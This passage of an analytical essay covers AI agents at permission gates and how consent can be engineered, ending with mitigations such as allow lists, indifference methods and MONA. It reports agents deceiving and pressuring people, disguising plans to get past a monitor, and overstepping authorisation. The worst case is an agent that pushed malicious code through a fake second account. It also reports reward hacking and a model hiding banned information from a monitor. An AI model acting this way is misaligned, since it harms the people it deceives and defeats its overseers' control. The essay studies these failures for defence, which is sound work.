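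The score was designed to reward broad improvement. It was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 40%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 57%. A method that made no progress on even one benchmark scored zero. Any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions was disqualified.

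The gains ranged from 26% of the gap for flattery to 82% for deception and 96% for exploiting a reward. The leading method also beat the untrained model on the held-back benchmark for all ten behaviours. The chosen methods did better in almost every comparison in an open-ended audit, where an AI tester leads the model through difficult conversations. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

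Variety seems to have been important. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. The benchmarks for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules, used three quite different attacks, so a method that worked on only one of them scored low. This supports Armstrong's hope, though it suggests the patches should come from several kinds of case. Designers of a permission gate could use the same method. They could train against selective reporting, bad timing and pressure together, score the result by the geometric mean, and test it on a route they had kept out of training. This would let them estimate f in the second model.

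The study and the experiment by Williams and colleagues rewarded different things, so their results conflict less than they might seem to. Williams and colleagues kept rewarding the model for pleasing the user while the filter operated, so training kept pushing the model towards whatever the filter let through. In the August study, nothing rewarded the model for going back to its old behaviour. Chen and colleagues say they didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An agent that is still being trained to finish gated tasks would be under that untested pressure.

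Their list also doesn't include engineered consent. The deception benchmarks concern a model saying something it knows is false, so a selective report of true facts would pass them. Flattery is probably the closest of the ten to what a gate has to prevent, and the methods closed the smallest share of the gap on it. Most of the models were also small. In a further test, though, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in the audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

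The study also had its own permission gate. Before an agent could run a training method, it needed approval from a monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, which checked the code for rule violations. The rules banned any use of benchmark data. The experimenters later searched all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed 39 cases. In ten, agents wrote new training data that copied a benchmark's format, which is close to what the rules banned. In eight, agents disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the monitor. One agent reasoned that if it varied the wording enough, it could defend its imitation of a test as a generic pattern.

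Eight cases out of 1,601 is about 0.5%, and none of them reached the top three in its group. The approver was a program that could read every line of code. Chen and colleagues count only the cheating they detected, and warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Still, a few of these agents tried to influence the approver without any instructions to be persuasive.

### Closing some advertising channels or all of them

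Governments have been blocking persuasion routes for decades by restricting tobacco advertising. Some have banned it only on television and radio, while others have banned nearly all of it, so we can compare partial bans with comprehensive ones. Tobacco companies are also determined optimizers, with large budgets and staff whose job is to find the next-best way to sell cigarettes.

In *Tobacco Advertising*, Saffer and Chaloupka (working paper 1999, journal article 2000) compared 22 wealthy countries. They estimated that a comprehensive set of advertising bans reduces tobacco consumption by 6.3%, and that a limited set has little or no effect. Saffer (2003), in *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption*, reports the same pattern in a second study of 102 countries.

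His explanation is substitution. When a government bans advertising in one medium, companies move their money to the remaining media and to other kinds of marketing, so total spending needn't fall. But each extra advertisement in the same medium sells less than the one before, so the same budget achieves less when it is spread across fewer outlets. *Studying the Effects of Alcohol Advertising on Consumption* compares this to forcing the same traffic onto fewer roads. The effect of a ban multiplies as substitution gets harder, and if new media appear, advertising becomes more effective again. This resembles the model in which patches generalise, where most of the benefit comes late and new options can undo it.

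It is well documented that tobacco companies move advertising money to the channels that remain open. *Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy* (Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues, 2007) reviews a study which found that after the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, total advertising spending fell at first, but spending on print rose strongly. When American states won an end to billboard advertising in a legal settlement with the industry, Saffer and Chaloupka predicted that it would have little effect on spending or smoking. A speaker at the US Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health later reported that companies had moved the billboard money into advertising and promotions in shops. Cigarette advertising in magazines had also risen, particularly in those with many young readers.

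The effect on smoking is more disputed. Blecher (2008), in *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption in developing countries*, points out that Saffer and Chaloupka found no reliable effect of either kind of ban when they used all their data from 1970 to 1992. They found an effect of comprehensive bans only when they restricted the analysis to 1984 onward, on the grounds that bans had varied little before then. Nelson (2003) analysed similar data and concluded that bans made no difference. He also objected that governments may pass bans because smoking is already falling, so the fall isn't necessarily due to the ban. Blecher criticises Nelson for reporting his models selectively and not controlling for changes in attitudes over time.

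Blecher analysed 51 countries, 30 of them developing, and found that limited bans on tobacco advertising reduce consumption but comprehensive bans have a far greater effect. Of the 24 studies in the review by Quentin and colleagues, 18 found lower consumption after a ban, but the reduction was statistically significant in only ten. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* examined four reviews of advertising bans, including that one, and reports that none found clear reductions in smoking. *Optimizing Tobacco Advertising Bans in Seven Latin American Countries*, a 2021 modelling study, collected published estimates, which range from 0% to 13.6% for intermediate bans, with 1% as its central figure, and from 5% to 23.5% for full bans.

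A newer analysis is more favourable to bans. *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) pooled 16 studies and found that bans were associated with 20% lower odds of smoking, equivalent to a smoking rate of about 21% instead of 25%. Bans were also associated with a 37% lower risk of taking up smoking, but not with quitting. According to the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, most of the studies looked only at partial bans, and all but one had a moderate or high risk of bias. The results therefore cast doubt on the claim that partial bans achieve nothing. The evidence suggests that blocking some channels helps a little in many places, and that blocking nearly all of them probably helps several times as much.

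Saffer and Chaloupka's 6.3% is also a small effect for a ban on almost all cigarette advertising. People smoke for many reasons besides advertising, and existing smokers are addicted. An approver's decision may depend much more on what the agent tells her, so blocking all the agent's persuasion routes could have a larger effect than blocking all cigarette advertising.

Finding all the routes is the harder part. Cigarette advertising uses fairly few channels, and it has to be visible to work, so inspectors can see it too. Even so, only 17 of the 182 parties to an international treaty that lists the channels have banned all of them, according to BMJ Group. An agent can win consent by omitting a fact or by waiting until Friday evening to ask, and neither gives an inspector anything comparable to see.

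## Consent requirements in practice: cookie banners and AI agents' permission prompts

European websites have worked under a kind of permission gate for years. A company must get a visitor's agreement before tracking her for advertising, and each agreement brings in money. Websites record every answer, so researchers can measure how changing the request changes the share of people who agree.

### What European law requires before tracking

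Websites track people mostly with cookies, small files that a site stores in a visitor's browser and can read later. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a site needs opt-in consent, based on clear information, before it stores or reads anything on a visitor's device that isn't strictly necessary for the service she asked for (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020, *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*). It may remember her login or shopping cart without asking, but it needs her consent to track her.

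The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, raised the standard for this consent. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and regulators and courts have interpreted what that requires of a banner. Continuing to browse doesn't count as agreement, and neither does leaving a pre-ticked box ticked. The option to refuse must appear at the same level as the option to accept, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The site must let visitors decide on each purpose separately, name every organisation that will process their data, and wait for their answer before processing it.

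The rules on cookie consent come close to requiring genuine consent. Lawmakers mostly described the consent they wanted and banned only a few specific tricks by name. But an inspector can't see whether a visitor understood the request or felt free to refuse it, so enforcement depends largely on what is visible, such as boxes, buttons and the number of clicks.

### What the banners looked like

Many sites buy their banners from specialist suppliers. In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues ran software over the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK and collected the designs of 680 banners from the five largest suppliers. They checked three conditions that software can test: that consent requires a clear action, that refusing everything takes no more clicks than accepting everything, and that no optional box is ticked in advance.

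| Design | Share of the 680 sites |
|---|---|
| Counts something other than a clear choice as consent | 32.5% |
| Has no "reject all" button at all | 50.1% |
| Ticks optional boxes in advance | 56.2% |
| Makes "reject all" as easy to reach as "accept all" | 12.6% |
| Meets all three conditions | 11.8% |

Some of the sites in the first row counted scrolling or closing the banner as agreement, and 16.8% of all the sites counted a visit alone as agreement. The last two rows are nearly equal, so almost every site that made refusal easy also met the other two conditions. The 11.8% is an upper limit on compliance, because the software couldn't judge the wording, the colours or the size of the buttons.

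The banners provided plenty of information. Sites that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315, and the descriptions averaged about 8,000 words, roughly half an hour's reading. All of it could have been accurate without informing anyone, like the list of 37 true reasons to delete a database.

In *Circumvention by design* (2020), Soe, Nordberg and colleagues checked 300 banners on news sites by hand for dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. They found dark patterns on 297 of the banners, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023). *Cookiescanner* (2023) reports that the most common kinds, neither of which requires a false statement, were interface interference, which highlights some options and hides others (45.3%), and obstruction, which makes one choice harder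 to carry out (43%).

### What happens when the refuse button moves

Nouwens and colleagues tested how much these designs affect people's answers by giving 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they visited in daily life. The pop-ups came in eight designs based on real ones, and each person saw every design four times. The researchers told participants to answer according to their own preferences.

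When the first page had an "accept all" button but no "reject all" button, consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points. People could still refuse by opening a second page, but 93% of all interactions stayed on the first page. Showing more detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. People ignored pop-ups in a strip along the page's edge 3.6 times as often as pop-ups that blocked the page, but the format made no difference to the answers they gave.

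The same people saw both versions, so different underlying preferences can't explain the gap. About 22 in 100 answers changed from no to yes because of where a button was. This roughly measures engineered consent, though it probably includes some people who didn't care either way. The sample was small, young and highly educated, and nobody in it lived in the EU, where people see such banners all the time.

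Nouwens and colleagues describe a larger experiment that found an even bigger effect, with acceptance rising from 0.16% to 83.55% when sites ticked the options in advance. So in a year when more than half the sites still ticked boxes in advance, a very high consent rate was weak evidence of what visitors wanted. QuantCast, one of the five suppliers, reported that over 90% of a billion users had consented.

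### Each rule and the response to it

The GDPR explicitly rules out pre-ticked boxes, and the EU's Court of Justice found that they weren't valid under the previous law either. Sixteen months after the GDPR took effect, 56.2% of the sites in the sample still used them. Those sites were continuing the forbidden practice, not substituting another for it, so they resembled the agent in the 100/60 example when the fine is too low to stop it from bypassing the gate. A four-year study of the earlier ePrivacy rules, also cited by Nouwens and colleagues, found that the share of sites breaking them stayed constant.

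Hiding the refusal on a second page is a close substitute for ticking the boxes in advance, since both make agreeing the easiest choice. Among the sites that had a "reject all" button, about three-quarters put it one page deep. But many sites used both designs at once, so the survey can't show that one replaced the other. France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, then began to impose serious fines. According to *Cookiescanner*, Google had to pay €150 million because visitors had to click a button on the first page before they could see the option to refuse. Google then complied by putting a "Reject all" button next to "Accept all" for European users. If the result from the 40 participants carries over, this change should have lowered consent considerably.

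According to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness*, the research on consent pop-ups didn't lead to a reform of the GDPR, but the EU took some account of it in a newer law, the Digital Services Act. That law restricts dark patterns in general, meaning interfaces that trick or mislead people when they make decisions.

Meta found another way to make refusal unattractive. From November 2023, Facebook and Instagram users in the EU could either agree to tracking for personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription for a version without advertisements. Both options were clearly visible, so a check that only counted clicks would have found little wrong, but refusing now required money instead of effort. I would call the offer a close substitute, because the tracking and its purpose stayed the same and agreeing was still easier than refusing.

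In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion that in most cases large platforms can't obtain valid consent through such offers if users may only agree or pay. It urged platforms to consider a free alternative without advertising based on people's behaviour. That November, Meta added a free option with less personalised advertisements, which uses less personal data. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms, for the months when users had only the original two choices. The new option was a larger change than the subscription because it altered the tracking itself as well as the terms for refusing it.

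It is much less clear how far consent fell at each of these steps, because the studies of banners compare designs at one moment and none follows the same site's consent rate from one rule to the next. But regulators needed several years and large fines to deal with a handful of visible tricks.

### How AI agents ask for permission

Coding agents usually ask for permission at the moment of action. The agent proposes a command or file change, and the software shows it to the user and waits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, can read and search files freely by default but has to ask before it runs commands or changes files. Users can also write rules that allow certain commands in advance, or switch the prompts off altogether. Agents that operate other applications can ask in the same way.

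Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of these permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval before starting work, which suggests that they examine some requests more closely than others. But rejecting a plan may also be an ordinary way to ask for changes, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

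Many users also remove all or much of the gate themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. About 62% had used the mode that skips prompts or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. An allow rule goes further than an approval in NVIDIA's sandbox, because it covers commands that nobody has thought of yet.

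To test how carefully people read, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate also fell as the session went on:

| Request | Share approved |
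|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt in Claude Code | 97% |
| Plan in Claude Code | 61% |
| Dangerous command early in a test session | about 83% |
| Dangerous command after 50 or more prompts | about 95% |

These figures show that approval can be weak evidence that a request is safe. If one request in 100 is dangerous, and the approver agrees to 86% of the dangerous ones and 97% of the rest, her approval lowers the probability that a request is dangerous from 1% to about 0.9%.

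That calculation combines real users with paid testers, who may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, since the same article announces a replacement, called auto mode, in which another AI model, a classifier, checks each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that it allowed. Both the classifier and the testers allowed 110 of the dangerous commands, about one in ten.

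Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. By its grading, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, though, and those who approve commands by hand may do different work.

### When an old yes covers a new action

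Approval of one action can also be taken as permission for another. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed change to shared code) as permission for a force-push, a command that can overwrite other people's work.

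Anthropic describes such agents as overeager and doesn't suggest that they were trying to win approval. The approver freely consented to a vague request, and the agent acted on a broad reading of it. This failure differs from engineered consent but has a similar effect, because an agent with a reason to act benefits from every ambiguity in what the approver said.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic was concerned that an agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision. When Anthropic tested a version that also received the agent's messages and the results of its actions, performance on the overeager cases got worse. Anthropic suspects that a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. A human approver who reads the agent's explanation faces the same problems and has less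 time to decide.

### The agent and the matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The change needed approval from one of the maintainers, who decide what goes into the project. Willison (2026) describes the submission as a response to an open task about a minor speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, he closed it because the task was open only to human contributors.

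The agent answered with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh responded by publishing his own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

Shambaugh had refused because of who was asking, so better code wouldn't have changed his answer. The agent could only give up or make the refusal unpleasant for him. The post fits the pattern of an agent that turns to pressure when a plain request fails, but there is limited evidence that the agent came up with this entirely by itself. The person who ran it later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's follow-up post, copied on Longterm Wiki, this person called it a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and had switched between models from several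 companies. They didn't explain why they left the agent running for six days after it published its post. Without the full instructions and logs, outsiders can't tell how much of the hostility came from the models and how much from the set-up.

### The agent that invented a second reviewer

The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it ran seven models through a total of 122 attempts at a hacking challenge, which required an agent to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in ten of these runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions the report counted.

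In the most serious run, the agent wrongly believed that getting its code into a real public project would help it complete the challenge. It asked the project's maintainer to accept a change containing malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who had no role in the project, noticed this and posted a warning.

The agent then tried several ways to persuade the maintainer. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, which carries a Reuters report, says that the agent first replied that the change was harmless. It then opened a second account as Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to agree that the code was clean and press the maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that the second account claimed to have done its own review. The agent also altered the code, said the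 malicious part was left over from private testing, and kept insisting that the maintainer accept the change.

Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment, checked his conclusion with Anthropic's Claude chatbot, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

A second opinion protects an approver only if it is independent, and here one agent controlled both accounts. Demir's own test was independent and resolved the question. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

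AISI tested the agents under unusual conditions, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by the intended route, and the agents had no instruction not to deceive people. In August AISI wasn't sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. But it also reported that agents acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

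AISI and Anthropic both published further analyses in October. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model took actions affecting real people in nine of its 43 runs, and that it kept attacking the project even after being told that its targets were real. This weakens the explanation that the agent thought everything was a game. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", and *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that it showed severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic also says that newer models began the same attack far less often when it replayed the situation. That is encouraging, but a replay tests a situation the developer already knows about.

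In 2026, agents also bypassed permission requirements without asking anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents involving the company's models partly to operational security and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm.

### What the record supports

The cookie record is the clearest evidence that a consent requirement can lead companies to put effort into getting consent. Companies chose the banner designs and earned money when users agreed, and the experiments show that the designs raised agreement. But much of the record shows companies simply breaking the rules, and companies may also have copied whatever banner their supplier offered without comparing designs. The differences between suppliers hint at this, since about a quarter of QuantCast's banners met the three conditions and almost none of the other suppliers' did.

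Anthropic's approval figures for agent prompts give no evidence that Claude words its requests to get a yes. Haste and habit are enough to explain why a tester approves a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones, and Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to reflex.

An agent has less to gain from persuasion when approvers click through prompts out of habit. If a plain request in the 100/60 example already succeeds 97% of the time, perfect persuasion would gain the agent only 3% of the 40 points at stake, or 1.2, which is less than the 5 it gives up to prepare a misleading request. If a plain request succeeds 61% of the time, the approval rate for plans, perfect persuasion would gain it 15.6 points. A company that got its staff to read prompts carefully would therefore get better evidence from each approval, but would also give its agents a stronger incentive to influence the answer.

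The two disputes with maintainers fit this, since in both the approver or a bystander was paying attention. In the AISI case the model was clearly applying pressure to get agreement, and it wasn't following an instruction to deceive. The matplotlib case happened outside any test, but the operator's role is uncertain. Two incidents aren't enough to establish how often agents pressure people in ordinary use, and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

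These sources lack several of the most useful measurements. Anthropic reports how often users approve actions, but not how often they would have refused if they had understood the action, so careless approvals can't be separated from ones users would stand by. It also doesn't report whether the agent's own description of a command changes the user's answer, or whether agents trained on tasks with permission prompts learn to describe their requests more favourably. The tester study could be adapted to measure the effect of the agent's description by showing half the testers a dangerous command with the agent's own explanation and the other half the same command with a fixed, neutral one. The difference in approvals would show how much the agent's explanation raises approvals beyond the effect of haste and habit.

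## Designs that do not depend on listing the routes

Designers can ban a persuasion route only if somebody has noticed it. They can avoid this dependence by specifying what the agent may do, removing its reason to influence the approver, limiting how much its message can change the approver's answer, or making it search less hard.

### Allow lists

Arbital's entry on the nearest unblocked strategy recommends that AIs work inside "conservative categories containing actively whitelisted strategies" rather than choose from everything they can conceive of except the banned parts. This is an allow list, which permits only what is on it. In the earlier example with numbered options, a ban on 50 to 100 failed when the agent gained options 101 to 120. A rule that permitted only 0 to 49 would have held, because the new options were not on the list.

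Designers can apply the same idea to requests. They decide which actions the agent may ask for and write a fixed form for each one. Software fills in as many fields as it can from records the agent doesn't control, and the approver sees only the completed form. This assumes designers can describe the useful requests in advance, and that each category will cover the same things in use as it did when they wrote it.

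The drawback is that an honest agent can't ask for anything useful that nobody listed. *MONA* makes a similar point about restricting agents to low-risk actions. Such a restriction works when people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to reach any given outcome, as when an agent manages a data centre's workload within safe limits. It works less well for an agent with general use of a computer. If designers forbid it to delete a file, for example, it can still overwrite every line.

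An allow list shifts the agent's incentive toward getting its action counted as listed. Suppose the approver grants 90% of requests labelled "routine maintenance" and 30% of those labelled "deletion of customer data". In the 100/60 example, that difference is worth 24 points, so the agent would give up as much as 24 points to have its deletion labelled as maintenance. If the agent chooses the label, it can pick the better one. If software assigns the label according to size, the agent can delete the database in a hundred small pieces. If the form shows when anyone last used the database, the agent can redirect other programs to a copy and wait, and every field on the form will still be true.

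Even so, the designers' problem is easier than before, because they can inspect files and commands but not the approver's beliefs. Narrow categories help them most. About half of Claude Code's command-line users have written rules that are also allow lists, but nearly all of these rules permit almost any command.

### Scoring the agent as if it had no influence

An agent tries to influence the approver because her answer affects its score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes changing how the agent is scored. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. The paper's example is a person's political beliefs, and an approver's beliefs about a request seem to qualify too.

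In their method, the designers first mark the delicate part on an influence diagram. They choose a default action for the agent and estimate what would happen to the delicate part if the agent took it. They then score every action the agent considers as if the delicate part had turned out that way, whatever the action would really do to it.

At a gate, the default could be a plain, complete request, which the approver in the 100/60 example grants 30% of the time. The agent then scores every request as if it had a 30% chance of approval. The plain request still scores 72, but the misleading one falls from 83 to 67 because preparing it still takes off 5 points. The well-timed and repeated requests score 68. The agent prefers the plain request, although nobody has told it that the others are wrong.

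Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent whose score assumes that the person stays put takes the long path, because pushing gains it nothing. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path. Similarly, an agent designed this way would act on an approval it received at a permission gate but wouldn't try to get one.

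Designers have to supply the model of the uninfluenced approver. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. The most principled is to simulate a trusted policy acting in the agent's place. Designers who can't do that can use a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or assume that it stays as it was at the start. The estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the approver. The approver's past answers are an obvious source for the estimate, but if the agent wrote the past requests, those answers already reflect its influence.

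*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a design that could provide a cleaner estimate. Some participants talk to a model with a covert goal, while a control group decides from static information cards without talking to the model. Gate designers could show some approvers a card about each kind of action and count how many agree. This would give a group average rather than a particular approver's answer, and somebody would still have to choose the facts on the card.

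Even with a perfect estimate, the agent can influence the approver without having any reason to. The method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that harm is unlikely unless someone aims for it. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. All three ways of estimating the baseline slowed the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

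Approvers don't seem stable either. Anthropic's paid testers approved dangerous commands more often after 50 prompts than at the start, and nothing suggests that the agent was trying to tire them. Approvers would still get tired even if path-specific scoring removed the agent's reason to tire them.

The method also does little to prevent influence that doesn't lower the agent's score. If "Stop paying for unused storage?" is as easy to write as "Delete the customer records?", both requests score 72, and the agent's choice between them depends on its habits. If training on other tasks has taught it to write attractive requests, it will probably keep doing so.

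Holding the chance of a yes fixed removes the reward for good influence as well as bad. Backing up the database before asking used to raise the agent's score from 72 to 76. With the chance fixed at 30%, the backup lowers the score to 64, so the agent skips it. Designers would have to reward the backup directly, which requires thinking of it in advance.

### Making the agent indifferent to the answer

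Stuart Armstrong, who proposed learning from patches, also worked on "indifference" methods, which adjust an agent's rewards so that it gains nothing by changing the probability of some event. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example close to a permission gate. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to someone without one. Half the visitors are old enough, and a visitor's looks correctly suggest whether they are two-thirds of the time. Checking someone's ID loses the robot a point. A human checks 1% of visitors at random, corrects any mistake and penalises the robot for it.

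The robot's expected score is about 0.50 points per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives one to everybody. The wristband was supposed to be evidence that the robot may serve someone, but the robot creates that evidence itself by handing out the wristbands.

One remedy is to base the reward on whether the visitor would have a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot can't influence this, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. Checking every ID works well as a scoring standard, though it would be a poor way to run the door. This is close to the path-specific method, and it also requires the designers to know what would have happened under the default.

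The other remedy uses real checks instead of a model. The robot's drink rewards count only for visitors whose ID the human happens to check. The robot doesn't know in advance who they will be, so its best policy is to treat everyone correctly. At a permission gate, designers could send a random 1% of requests to a reviewer who investigates from scratch without reading the agent's case, and credit the agent for an approval only in those cases. For every 1,000 requests, the reviewer would do ten full investigations. The agent would learn slowly because the other 990 answers wouldn't count. The agent must not be able to predict or influence which requests are reviewed.

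In the 100/60 example, designers can also give the agent 40 extra points when the approver refuses, so that, as in the shutdown-button model, approval and refusal are worth the same to it. But if another gated action would be worth 200 points and the approver would never allow it, the agent does best to ask for that action, accept the refusal and collect 140 points in compensation. It then has no reason to ask for anything she might want.

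How the compensation is calculated matters a great deal. Carey examined a simple version in which a system that shuts down receives whatever it would have expected once it reached the point where people could press the button. The system could still have a reason to avoid reaching that point, or to turn itself into a system without a button. Similarly, an agent at a permission gate could have a reason to avoid asking. Carey suggests basing the compensation on what the system would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

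Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that designers can use indifference without understanding the agent's original reward, and that it should persist in agents much more capable than the people controlling them. Their proofs assume that the agent knows exactly how its world works. They also note that, in one of their methods, an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting its compensation scheme, so it has no incentive to keep it. They suggest adjusting the compensation slightly to make the scheme more stable.

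### Rewarding a plan before its results

MONA, the training method whose effect on incentives came up earlier, needs no model of an uninfluenced approver. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards that arrive many steps later, so an agent can learn to prepare the ground for them. MONA credits an action a in state s only with

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. She judges without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look sensible to her.

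*MONA* compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The trainers rewarded the tests for being correct but not for covering the problem. They ran each method ten times, with the same rewards at each step. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so trivial code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the trainers had kept back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. The model with ordinary training resembles the agent that tests four of the seven parts of its software update, except that it worked out which tests were easy to pass.

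In the second test, the model decided on loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then decided from the rewritten version alone. The experimenters had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise, and a human approver would probably miss the slant too. With MONA, the model did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

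The third test used a simple grid on which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game after the first box, unless the agent has blocked its view with the other box. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and scored twice, but MONA's agent didn't. With noisier judgments from the overseer, MONA's agent needed to plan further ahead to perform well, but there was still a planning range at which it did the task without cheating.

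The protection depends on the basis for the overseer's judgment. In the loan task, the experimenters replaced the rater with a fixed model that went on to make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval. The model being trained again learned to slant its summaries. Trainers should therefore reward a request based on how good the plan looks to the approver, not on whether it later succeeds. *MONA* ranks ways of constructing approval, from a human's own prediction, which is the safest, to replaying the real outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returns to the grid with a learned approval signal, and treats where on this range the guarantees start to weaken as an open problem.

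MONA rules out strategies that the overseer can't follow, even good ones. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would have marked it down. Partly for this reason, *MONA* advised in January 2025 against training the systems of the time with the method and recommended better monitoring instead. That advice predates the incidents that AISI reported in 2026.

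The main remaining weakness at a permission gate is the single persuasive request. *MONA* acknowledges that its method can't prevent flattery in individual replies, and that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer judges it can make this kind of failure more likely. A gate where the agent argues for its own request allows such explanations.

### Answers that the agent's message can't move far

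An approver can also protect herself by fixing in advance how she will respond. Economists study a version of this called delegation, a problem Bengt Holmström first worked on in the 1970s. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) models a principal, the person with authority, whose agent knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. She can't pay the agent according to what it does. Instead, she commits to a set of permitted decisions, and the agent picks the one it likes best. The paper shows that the best set for her is a single unbroken range when the two sides' preferences are similar enough.

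Suppose an agent knows how many gigabytes of old logs a company should delete, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. The agent always wants to delete 20 gigabytes more. The approver wants to delete as close to the right amount as possible, and large misses matter more to her than small ones, so the table gives the square root of the average squared miss for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Typical miss, in gigabytes |
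|---|---|
| She always deletes 50 | 29 |
| She listens to the agent and then decides | 25 |
| The agent decides | 20 |
| The agent decides, up to a limit of 80 | 17 |

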